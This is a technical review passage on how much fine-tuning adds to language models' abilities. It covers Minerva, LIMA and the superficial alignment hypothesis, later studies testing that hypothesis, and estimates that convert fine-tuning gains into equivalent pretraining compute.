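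| Test | 8B: training | 8B: voting | 62B: training | 62B: voting | 540B: training | 540B: voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.6 | 11.3 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 24.8 | 16.7 |
| OCWCourses | 6.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 2.3 | 19.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 13.6 | 7.8 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 11.1 |

Mathematical training contributed more than voting on MATH at every model size, but it added little to the largest model's score on GSM8K. There, Minerva 540B with voting scored 22 points higher than PaLM 540B without it, and 19.7 of those points came from voting. PaLM 540B had already set the previous GSM8K record of 74.4% using 40 votes per problem. With voting for both models, the mathematical training adds only 4.1 points. For MMLU-STEM, the voting column also reflects a change in prompting, because the team asked for step-by-step reasoning only when using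 voting.

The largest model's short training can't fully explain its small gain on GSM8K, because the same 26 billion tokens raised its MATH score by 24.8 points. The extra training helped more with the kind of problems in MATH, which general pretraining had taught the model less well. GSM8K problems are in everyday English and need only arithmetic, and PaLM's score on them had already risen from 4.1% at 8 billion parameters to 56.5% at 540 billion. MATH problems are in LaTeX and require techniques from school competitions, and the same increase in size had raised PaLM's score only from 1.5% to 8.8%.

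Minerva 8B beat the much larger PaLM 540B on MATH, 14.1% to 8.8%, but scored only 16.2% on GSM8K, where PaLM scored 56.5%. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the compute-equivalent gain accordingly range from about 5 times on GSM8K to more than 67 times on MATH.

Minerva can solve nearly a third of the undergraduate problems according to the preprint's abstract and the full text in the conference proceedings, but nearly a quarter according to the abstract on the conference's web page. The preprint and the proceedings paper have the same results table, in which, with voting, the largest model solved 30.8% and the 62B model solved 23.5%. On a single attempt, the largest model solved 17.6%, or 48 of the 272 problems.

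These scores are now far out of date. The 8-billion-parameter model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues scores 44.2% on MATH in a single attempt, beating Minerva 540B with about a sixtieth of the parameters. *Llemma* (2023), which describes an open model built in a similar way, had already reported better results than Minerva's at 7 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems

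MATH has 12,500 problems, of which 5,000 form the test and the rest are for training. None of the scores above involved training on that set deliberately. Lewkowycz and colleagues then tried it, fine-tuning both PaLM 8B and Minerva 8B on the training problems and their worked solutions. They ran this supervised fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt:

| Training on MATH | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B |
|---|---|---|
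| None | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| With four fixed examples in the prompt | 5.6% | 13.4% |
| With four random examples in the prompt | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| With no examples in the prompt | 5.6% | 13.0% |

Fine-tuning almost quadrupled PaLM's score but slightly lowered Minerva's. Minerva's score fell even though the team selected the fine-tuned models by their accuracy on the test itself, which tends to overstate the benefit of fine-tuning.

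The fine-tuning on worked solutions ran for 3,000 steps of 128 sequences. If each sequence held 2,048 tokens, the model processed at most 786 million tokens, or 0.1% of PaLM's pretraining. This raised PaLM 8B's score by 4.1 points. The continued pretraining took about 200 times as much compute and raised the score by 12.6 points. The fine-tuning gained much more per unit of compute, but it left PaLM far below Minerva's score and added nothing when applied after the continued pretraining.

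Lewkowycz and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning becomes less useful as the earlier training data gets better and more varied. The two kinds of training overlap, and Minerva had probably already learned from billions of tokens of papers and web pages what PaLM learned from a few thousand solutions, such as how to lay out an answer or which steps are common.

If PaLM 8B already had most of Minerva's ability and lacked only the habit of writing competition solutions, fine-tuning it on thousands of them should have brought its score close to Minerva's 14%. Fine-tuning closed only about a third of the gap, which suggests that much of the rest was knowledge or skill added by Minerva's training. This evidence is indirect, since a short fine-tuning run may not elicit everything a model can do, and it comes only from the smallest model size.

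Minerva 8B also still had room to improve. Voting over repeated attempts raised the same model's score to 25.4% without further training, so it could often find the right answer but not reliably give it on a single attempt. Fine-tuning on MATH did not make it more reliable. The diminishing returns therefore apply to training on human-written solutions like those in MATH, and other kinds of training might still have helped.

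### Checks for memorized problems

Some MATH problems are on the web with their solutions, and Minerva trained on web pages about mathematics. If those pages included the test problems, a high score would be weak evidence of mathematical ability. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran three checks, all with the 62B model on MATH.

Minerva's developers first searched the training data for problems the model might have memorized. They took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the model's sampled answers agreed most, because a model should be most consistent on answers it has memorized. They compared each problem and its answer with 500-character pieces of the mathematical web pages, using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. They read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

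In another check for memorization, the team took 20 problems that the model had solved by majority voting and changed either the wording or the numbers, correcting the answer where necessary. A model that had memorized the originals should do worse on the altered versions, but Minerva's accuracy was similar on both.

The team also generated 256 solutions for each of the 5,000 test problems and compared them with the official ones. For 160 problems, at least one correct solution had a BLEU score of 80 or more out of 100, meaning the text was nearly identical. Most of these solutions were short, so the resemblance may be natural. When the team discarded the solutions most similar to the official ones and recounted the votes, accuracy fell little, if at all, even with fairly strict limits on similarity. Even if the model had memorized all 160 and could not otherwise have solved them, its voting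 score would fall by only 3.2 points, from 43.4% to about 40%.

These checks make it unlikely that copying explains a jump from 4.4% to 27.6%, but they are weaker against subtler kinds of exposure. The search covered the web pages but not the research papers or PaLM's original pretraining data, and only 20 altered problems were tested. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI paper on checking mathematical solutions, points out that people post rephrased MATH problems online and that text matching can miss them. OpenAI therefore could not rule out a slight inflation of its own MATH scores. Minerva may also have learned from problems that closely resemble the test problems without being copies. That would be real learning, but it might help most on problems of the same type.

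Outside MATH, Minerva 62B scored 57% on Poland's national mathematics exam, equal to the national average in 2021, and the 540B model scored 65%. The sample question the team published is from the May 2022 exam. If the scores are from that exam, the questions were newer than the mathematical training data, which ended in January 2022.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The automatic grading checks only the final answer, so a faulty solution can be marked correct. To find out how often this happened, Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva 62B's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 at each of the five difficulty levels. They estimated that 8% of solutions with the correct final answer had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The share was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest. The overall figure is low partly because most of the model's correct answers were to easier problems.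 Removing 8% of the correct answers would lower the model's single-attempt score from 27.6% to about 25%, still far above PaLM's 4.4%.

Faulty reasoning matters more when a test gives credit for any success among many attempts. Minerva 62B reached the correct final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH problems. The team examined problems where only one attempt had succeeded and voting had failed, and estimated that about 30% of those successes rested on bad reasoning. After correcting for this, they estimated that the model could solve more than 68% of problems with sound reasoning within 256 attempts, still well over twice its single-attempt score.

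## LIMA and the claim that a thousand examples suffice (2023)

In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and three universities fine-tuned a language model on fewer than a million tokens, compared with the 26 to 164 billion used in Minerva's continued pretraining. The name stands for "less is more for alignment", where alignment means turning a base model into a helpful assistant. People often liked the fine-tuned model's answers at least as well as those of the leading commercial chatbots. The researchers took this as strong evidence that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining.

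### The thousand examples

The team wanted prompts on as many subjects as possible, with answers that all sounded like the same assistant. They took 750 examples from websites where people ask for help or post stories, and wrote or edited the other 250. Multiplying the number of examples from each source by their average length gives the approximate token counts:

| Source | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
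| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 128,000 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 130,000 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 365,000 |
| Reddit story prompts | 150 | 46,000 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 75,000 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, lightly edited | 50 | 16,000 |

The team took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10 and was 1,200 to 4,096 characters long. They dropped answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, because an assistant would not write that way. They also took 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, using each title as the prompt and the article as the answer. These articles make up nearly half of all the training tokens. The team chose stories from Reddit by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes.

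The team's own answers usually acknowledge the question before answering it. Thirteen of their prompts are harmful requests, which the team refused in whole or in part, explaining why. The last 50 examples come from an existing collection of language tasks, such as summarizing and paraphrasing.

### A compute share below 0.001%

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters that Meta had pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They trained it for 15 passes over a thousand examples totaling about 750,000 tokens, or 11.25 million tokens in all. Fine-tuning therefore used about 0.0008% as much compute as pretraining. The share for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning was about 175 times larger.

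The team didn't use the final checkpoint from this training. They picked one from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers to 50 prompts they had set aside. They had to judge by eye because prediction error on unseen text, the usual automatic measure, got worse as the answers got better. The compute share excludes this work and the writing of the examples, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a significant effort that would be hard to scale up.

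### What people preferred

A second group of the researchers wrote 230 test prompts, and the team added 70 from Reddit. The two groups had been in contact beforehand, so the test prompts were not fully independent of the training prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to each prompt with another model's and marked which was better, or that neither was.

People judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Anthropic's Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. The other models' answers are from April 2023, and all of these models are long outdated.

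The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative about data, because both models started from LLaMA-65B and the difference between them must come from the fine-tuning. The team made Alpaca 65B by fine-tuning on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated, and people tended to prefer LIMA.

Each conversation in LIMA's training set was a single question and answer. In ten live conversations, the team graded 45.2% of the model's replies as excellent, and 15 of 42 failed to do what the user asked. The team then added 30 longer dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose to 76.1%, and only 1 of 46 replies failed. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model much about the world or language, so the gain looks like elicitation, though ten conversations are a small test.

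### What makes a small dataset good

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- **Diversity:** 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. The two sources also differ in other ways.
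- **Quality:** the filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than unfiltered ones.
- **Quantity:** the grade stayed flat as the team increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold.

The claim that "less is more" is based on the finding that helpfulness grades stayed flat as the number of training examples grew. That finding does not show whether accuracy in mathematics or programming would also have stayed flat.

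Selecting examples carefully by hand may be unnecessary. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these and, separately, on LIMA's examples. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the long examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and those of the model trained on LIMA's examples in 28.3%. An automatic grader had given most of the long examples only middling marks for quality. With Llama-2-13B, LIMA's examples did better until the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the long answers.

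AI judges' tendency to favour long answers probably doesn't explain the result, because the two models wrote answers of similar length. When Zhao and colleagues made models trained on other Alpaca data write longer answers, the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. So the experiment weakens the case for LIMA's selection method but supports the claim that about a thousand examples are enough to make a model's answers more appealing.

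### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with their "superficial alignment hypothesis". They propose that a model gets its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains many kinds of writing, such as forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries and lists of exam questions. On this view, fine-tuning would mostly teach the model to write like a helpful assistant, and a small set of examples should be enough for that.

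*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that pretraining sets the true ceiling on performance, and cites a model that learned to reason at length from about a thousand worked solutions. But the success of a small dataset shows only that the model needed little from it, and doesn't rule out further gains from a larger one.

If fine-tuning teaches only a format, a good prompt might do the same job without training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first examined what fine-tuning had changed by having Llama-2-7B-chat, the tuned version of Llama-2-7B, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the models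 disagreed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

This is suggestive, but it understates what fine-tuning might do. The base model was always given the tuned model's answer up to that point, which helps it continue in the same way. A few tokens can also determine whether an answer is right, such as when a solution adds two numbers instead of multiplying them.

Lin and colleagues then left the base models untrained and put a description of a good assistant and three example answers in front of every question. This prompt, called URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded their safety. The averages were:

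| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples can't have taught the models what they needed to know to answer 1,000 varied questions, so the hypothesis holds up well for this kind of conversation. But the base models with URIAL remained weak at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues caution that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

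### Why preference is not ability

People can prefer an answer for its tone or layout and may not notice its errors. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse.

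The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained model did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, fell from 17 to 10.

Training on the subject of the test did help. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, the same base model's score rose from 17 to 22, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 27. ChatGPT scored 31. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with short factual questions, since the training examples imitated the test.

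Gudibande and colleagues still agree that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts their finding that a model can copy a style without gaining ability. The finding counts against using preferences as evidence of ability, including the preferences in the LIMA study.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared preference and accuracy directly. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 training problems from the subject of the test. GPT-4o then judged the two models' answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study:

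| | Accuracy: LIMA examples | Accuracy: subject examples | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred subject model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge nearly always preferred the model that solved far fewer problems, but on SubQA, whose questions require combining two facts, it preferred the more accurate model. Preference is therefore an unreliable measure of ability.

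For the same reason, the LIMA results cannot be used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. The calculation requires scores from untuned models of several sizes on the same test, but Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA only with other tuned models, most of them from companies that had not published their training compute.

Better data would not solve the problem. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B averaged a grade of 2.90 with a plain prompt, and Llama-2-70B, which had about ten times the pretraining compute, averaged 3.33. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's grade to 4.47. Extending a line through the two untuned grades would give a compute-equivalent gain of about 4,500. The gain is so large because untuned models of any size often repeat the question or write more questions instead of answering. More pretraining does little to change this, but a few examples can fix it.

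### Abilities that keep improving with more examples

If fine-tuning only taught a format, scores should stop rising once the model had learned it. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on growing numbers of examples and found that a power law fitted the scores:

score = a × D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples, and a and b depend on the model and the task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives a score of about 36% with 100 training problems, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 1.35. For coding, where b is 23.43, it multiplies the score by only 1.10. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because for GSM8K it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

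The team also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. The models showed a similar trend on a newer set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

Most of this improvement could still be elicitation. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it. Their accuracy figures don't show how often the base model succeeds when given many attempts, which would help distinguish improved reasoning from elicitation.

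Fine-tuning can add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining, then asked questions that required combining an event with other information. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. In a copy they had first fine-tuned to answer questions in steps, it rose from 27% to 55%. This rules out the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining, though Zhou and colleagues had claimed only that it "almost entirely" does. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on sufficiently good demonstrations may also teach a model to do things it would not have done on its own.

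Style is harder to separate from ability in reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. Li, Yang and colleagues (*What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, 2025) repeated Lin and colleagues' token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a much smaller base model. The disagreements were again mostly stylistic, with words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences. With ordinary assistants, disagreement fades as the answer goes on, but with the reasoning model it settled at around 30% of tokens. Disagreement stayed low when the small model was also a reasoning model, so the difference in size can't be the main cause. But "wait" affects more than tone if the model then checks its work and finds a mistake.

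In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. For statements containing a negation, the probes were right nearly all the time in every model he tested, even though several base models did poorly when asked the same question. Later training corrected the answers by teaching the models to use information they already had.

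The same kind of training made answers worse on average in a second task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock considers his results on the models' representation of the text largely consistent with the hypothesis. But in the two models he could follow through each stage of training, the changes that mattered for this task were in the early layers, so fine-tuning had done more than adjust the last step before the answer.

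### The hypothesis as program length

Much of this dispute arises because "knowledge", "capability" and "format" have no agreed measure, so both sides can cite the same result as support. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these terms with a single measure, the length of a computer program.

A task, in their definition, consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For a task T and a target score δ, they define the task complexity as

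C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems would have to contain a great deal about English and arithmetic. Now let the program use a trained model θ without counting the model's parameters towards its length. The shortest such program has length C(T, δ | θ), and the saving is the information that the model contains about the task:

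I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one.

No method can compute the shortest length in general. What the team can do is write a program that works and measure it, which gives an upper limit. They count the Python script and any data or parameters it carries, but not standard software libraries. They tried three kinds of program:

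1. **Prompts.** The program stores instructions or examples and puts them in front of each question, as URIAL does.
2. **Training data.** The program stores some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
3. **Changed parameters.** The program stores a small set of additional parameters, already trained, and attaches them to the model.

The first two kinds use the model to compress their text. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token given one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the length.

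The team used three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion), mostly as they were at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. Without adaptation, the models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or roughly 90 words of plain text) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. On translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures textual overlap, from 22.6 to 34.4.

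Most programs this short were prompts. The script for a prompting program takes 3,704 bits, which would leave about 650 bits for the prompt in the GSM8K case. That is too little text to contain the skill of solving word problems, and a prompt doesn't train the model. This is strong evidence that the base model already had the ability and that the untuned score greatly understated it.

Higher scores took far more information. The largest model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times longer than the one that gave 72.2%. This helps reconcile the hypothesis with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a tiny program can bring out most of a model's performance even if the last few points need much more data. Whether the adaptation counts as superficial therefore depends on the score required.

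Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). That study counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could gain it through changes to its output layer, the last step before it chooses a token. Such changes were enough to make a model safer, but left a gap on GSM8K-style mathematics. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, changing only the output layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. The gap may therefore exist because this is a poor way to adapt the model, so it isn't good evidence that mathematics needs deeper changes.

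Under the new definition, a short program can confirm the hypothesis for a task, but failing to find one can't refute it, because one may still exist. The team also sets no limit on how long a program can be and still count as superficial. They could not estimate how complex the tasks are without a model, so the saving I(T, δ; θ) remains unmeasured.

A program's length also doesn't limit how long it runs. A short program containing the rules of chess and a learning algorithm can become a strong player through millions of practice games. A short program that trains a model could likewise give the model a new ability. The length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. The additional parameters in the third kind came from training on full datasets, with 395,000 examples for mathematics. "Only kilobytes" therefore describes the amount of information and doesn't imply a small compute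 share or a small dataset.

The last experiment compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits, enough to store a full copy of its parameters, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. The post-trained model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely changed its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

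The rise in SmolLM3's best score suggests that later training also added something, but the comparison can't show what. The finished model's training included material based on GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the rise. The model also went through 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training and related stages, 40% of the 8 trillion in its first stage of pretraining.

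## Converting the gains into pretraining compute (2023 onward)

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues calculated compute-equivalent gains for more than a dozen published ways of improving a trained model. They ran no experiments of their own and took the scores from the original papers. Most of the methods add a tool, a prompt or a way of choosing among many answers. In four cases the improvement comes from new fine-tuning data:

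| Fine-tuning | Compute share | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva, on mathematical text | 3.3% to 21% by token count | about 5 on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, over 67 on MATH and OCWCourses |
| Programming puzzles that the model wrote itself | 0.04% | over 22 |
| Orca, on explanations by stronger models | 2.5% | about 10 |
| InstructGPT, on demonstrations and human preferences | 0.31% | over 3,900 in human preference, over 130 on three language tests, none on many others |

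The gains depend heavily on which untuned models were available for comparison. Minerva is the clearest example because its scores cover three model sizes and four tests.

### Minerva, test by test

Google pretrained all three sizes of PaLM on the same number of tokens, so PaLM 540B took about 67 times as much compute as PaLM 8B. Minerva 8B beats PaLM 540B on MATH, which puts the gain there above 67. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM no Minerva model beats a larger PaLM model, so an estimate needs a fitted line. If the line runs through the smallest and largest PaLM models, the calculation reduces to

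gain = 67^(points added by fine-tuning ÷ points PaLM gained from 67 times the compute)

On MATH, PaLM gained 7.3 points from the extra compute and Minerva 8B gained 12.6 from its training. The exponent is 1.73 and the gain is about 1,400, near the published 1,700. The same formula gives these gains for the other sizes and tests:

| Test | 8B | 62B | 540B | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,400 | 640,000 | 1.6 million | 1,700 |
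| OCWCourses | 105 | 190 | 2,700 | 67 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 5 |
| MMLU-STEM | 4.8 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 5 |

The published figures fit the 8B model on the two harder tests and the 62B model on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues fitted their line to more than two points, which explains most of the remaining difference. A line through all three PaLM sizes gives the 8B model about 1,600 on MATH and 70 on OCWCourses.

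The published gain of 5 times for GSM8K therefore applies to only one model size. For the largest model, the same kind of training helped only as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.2. These gains are not adjusted for the compute used in the extra training. The adjustment hardly matters when that share is 0.04%, but it does for Minerva. Its 8B model used 21% more compute, which lowers its gain on GSM8K from 2.6 times to about 2.2.

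The MATH figures for the two larger models can't be right. PaLM gains only about 4 points on MATH for each tenfold increase in compute, so every 4 points that fine-tuning adds multiplies the compute estimate by ten. By that estimate, PaLM would have needed about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to match Minerva 62B, nearly ten thousand times the compute Davidson and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. They call some of their own fitted figures implausibly high and conclude that a straight line doesn't capture how PaLM's scores grow.

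PaLM's MATH scores rise faster at larger scales, by 2.9 points from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by 4.4 from 62 to 540 billion. Extrapolating at the second rate would lower the 8B model's estimated gain from 1,400 to about 900, and a curve that kept steepening would lower it further. The bound of 67 is much safer because it needs no extrapolation and because Minerva 8B leads PaLM 540B by 5.3 points, or about 265 of the 5,000 test problems.

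The same bound is weak on OCWCourses, which has 272 problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues report 7.7% for Minerva 8B, or 21 problems, and 7.1% for PaLM 540B, which matches no whole number exactly (19 would be 7.0% and 20 would be 7.4%). Minerva 8B therefore leads by one or two problems, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. Minerva 62B leads PaLM 540B more clearly, with 35 problems solved, but that comparison supports a bound of only about 9.

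### Programming puzzles, Orca and Codex

Haluptzok and colleagues (2022) had language models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions in Python, and fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a million such examples contain about 100 million tokens, or 0.04% of the models' pretraining. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, improved more from this fine-tuning than it would have from being scaled up to 2.7 billion parameters, the largest size in its family. The larger model took 22 times the compute, which gives the lower bound of 22 on the gain from fine-tuning.

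The models had not been fine-tuned for code beforehand, and Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain for models that start out stronger. The scores are also pass@100, as are some of the Codex results. The models generated their own training examples, and the Python interpreter only checked which ones worked, so much of the gain presumably comes from eliciting abilities the models already had.

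In a separate experiment, training a smaller model on a larger one's solutions raised its score from 7.5% to 21.5% when the solutions were unchecked and to 38.2% when they were checked. The 0.04% figure excludes the compute used to write the puzzles and solutions, including those that failed.

Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) created Orca by distillation, fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained it on 6 million examples for four epochs. At about 1,000 tokens per example, this added about 24 billion tokens to the 1 trillion used in pretraining. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took ten times as much compute to train.

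This tenfold figure is little more than a guess. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed that it lay between GPT-3's and a tenth of GPT-4's estimated compute. That range is 4 to 24 times Orca's compute, and they took its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. ChatGPT is also a fine-tuned model, although the compute-equivalent gain is defined by comparison with an untuned one. They note that the method can't improve the largest models, because it needs a stronger model as the teacher. The 2.5% excludes the teacher's compute.

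Davidson and colleagues give no figure for Codex's code training, but OpenAI's published scores allow a rough estimate. Codex-300M matched GPT-J on HumanEval with one attempt per problem and did better with a hundred. GPT-J took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Pretraining a model of Codex-300M's size on 300 billion tokens takes 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 28 times less. Including the 100 billion tokens of code training lowers the ratio to about 21.

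GPT-J comes from a different developer and had different pretraining data, 8% of which was code. If that share holds for its 400 billion training tokens, it had seen about 32 billion tokens of code, a third of what Codex received. Comparing the two therefore measures the value of additional code training, rather than of code training as a whole. GPT-3 would be the natural baseline for the latter, but it scored near zero on HumanEval at every size. A line through those scores is flat and never reaches Codex's score, so the gain can't be converted into a finite amount of pretraining compute.

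### Which way the errors run

The method pushes the figures upwards, partly because PaLM 540B saw only 1.4 tokens per parameter in pretraining, compared with the roughly 20 recommended by the compute-optimal recipe of 2022. With the same compute, Google could have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens, which would probably have scored higher on MATH. The bound of 67 therefore holds relative to the PaLM models Google built, but may not hold relative to the best use of the same compute. PaLM 8B saw about 90 tokens per parameter, more than the recipe recommends. This has the opposite effect on the figures, but is a smaller departure from the recipe.

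Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to measure it for chain-of-thought prompting. They had found gains of about 9 or more on several tests using PaLM. With a model family they expected to be better trained, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. (The eighth is the algebra test on which the larger model did worse.) They attribute part of the drop to the tests, most of which involved less mathematics. They did not repeat the calculation for fine-tuning, so the size of the error there is unknown.

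A second source of overestimation is tests on which more pretraining barely raises the score. Davidson and colleagues answer that experiments can identify such cases and exclude or correct them. That answer applies to GPT-3 on HumanEval, but it is harder to apply to PaLM on MATH, where scores are low yet still rise with more pretraining.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tests and comparisons. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does well, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that researchers are also more likely to include larger untuned models when the comparison favors their method. When a test allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest gain.

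InstructGPT has the largest figure of the four, 3,900. This is the product of a bound of 30 for supervised fine-tuning and a bound of 130 for reinforcement learning, and it is based on how often people preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement learning trained the model to win that kind of comparison, which Davidson and colleagues say makes the result too optimistic. There was no gain on many ordinary language tests.

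They defend the estimates as a whole by arguing that many uncertain estimates can be informative together, and that these suggest improvements equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by one or two orders of magnitude. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't remove errors that mostly run in the same direction.

Some of the published figures may, however, be too low. The bounds of 22, 67 and 130 are the compute ratios between the largest and smallest models in three families. A small tuned model that beats the largest untuned model in its family might also beat a larger one, if one existed.

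SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, later extended the analysis to ask how fast such gains grow. It concluded that existing data was insufficient and that answering the question would require experiments. It listed its reliance on an ill-defined "average task" among the serious limitations of its analysis.

### Giving every model the same preparation

All these calculations assume that the untuned model really is untuned. But from late 2023, developers increasingly put instructions and exam-style questions into pretraining itself, or chose their pretraining data by how well it raised test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating because the model may have practised only the same kind of question, without seeing the test's own questions.

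They examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing at random. Below the threshold c, more compute doesn't help, and above it accuracy rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

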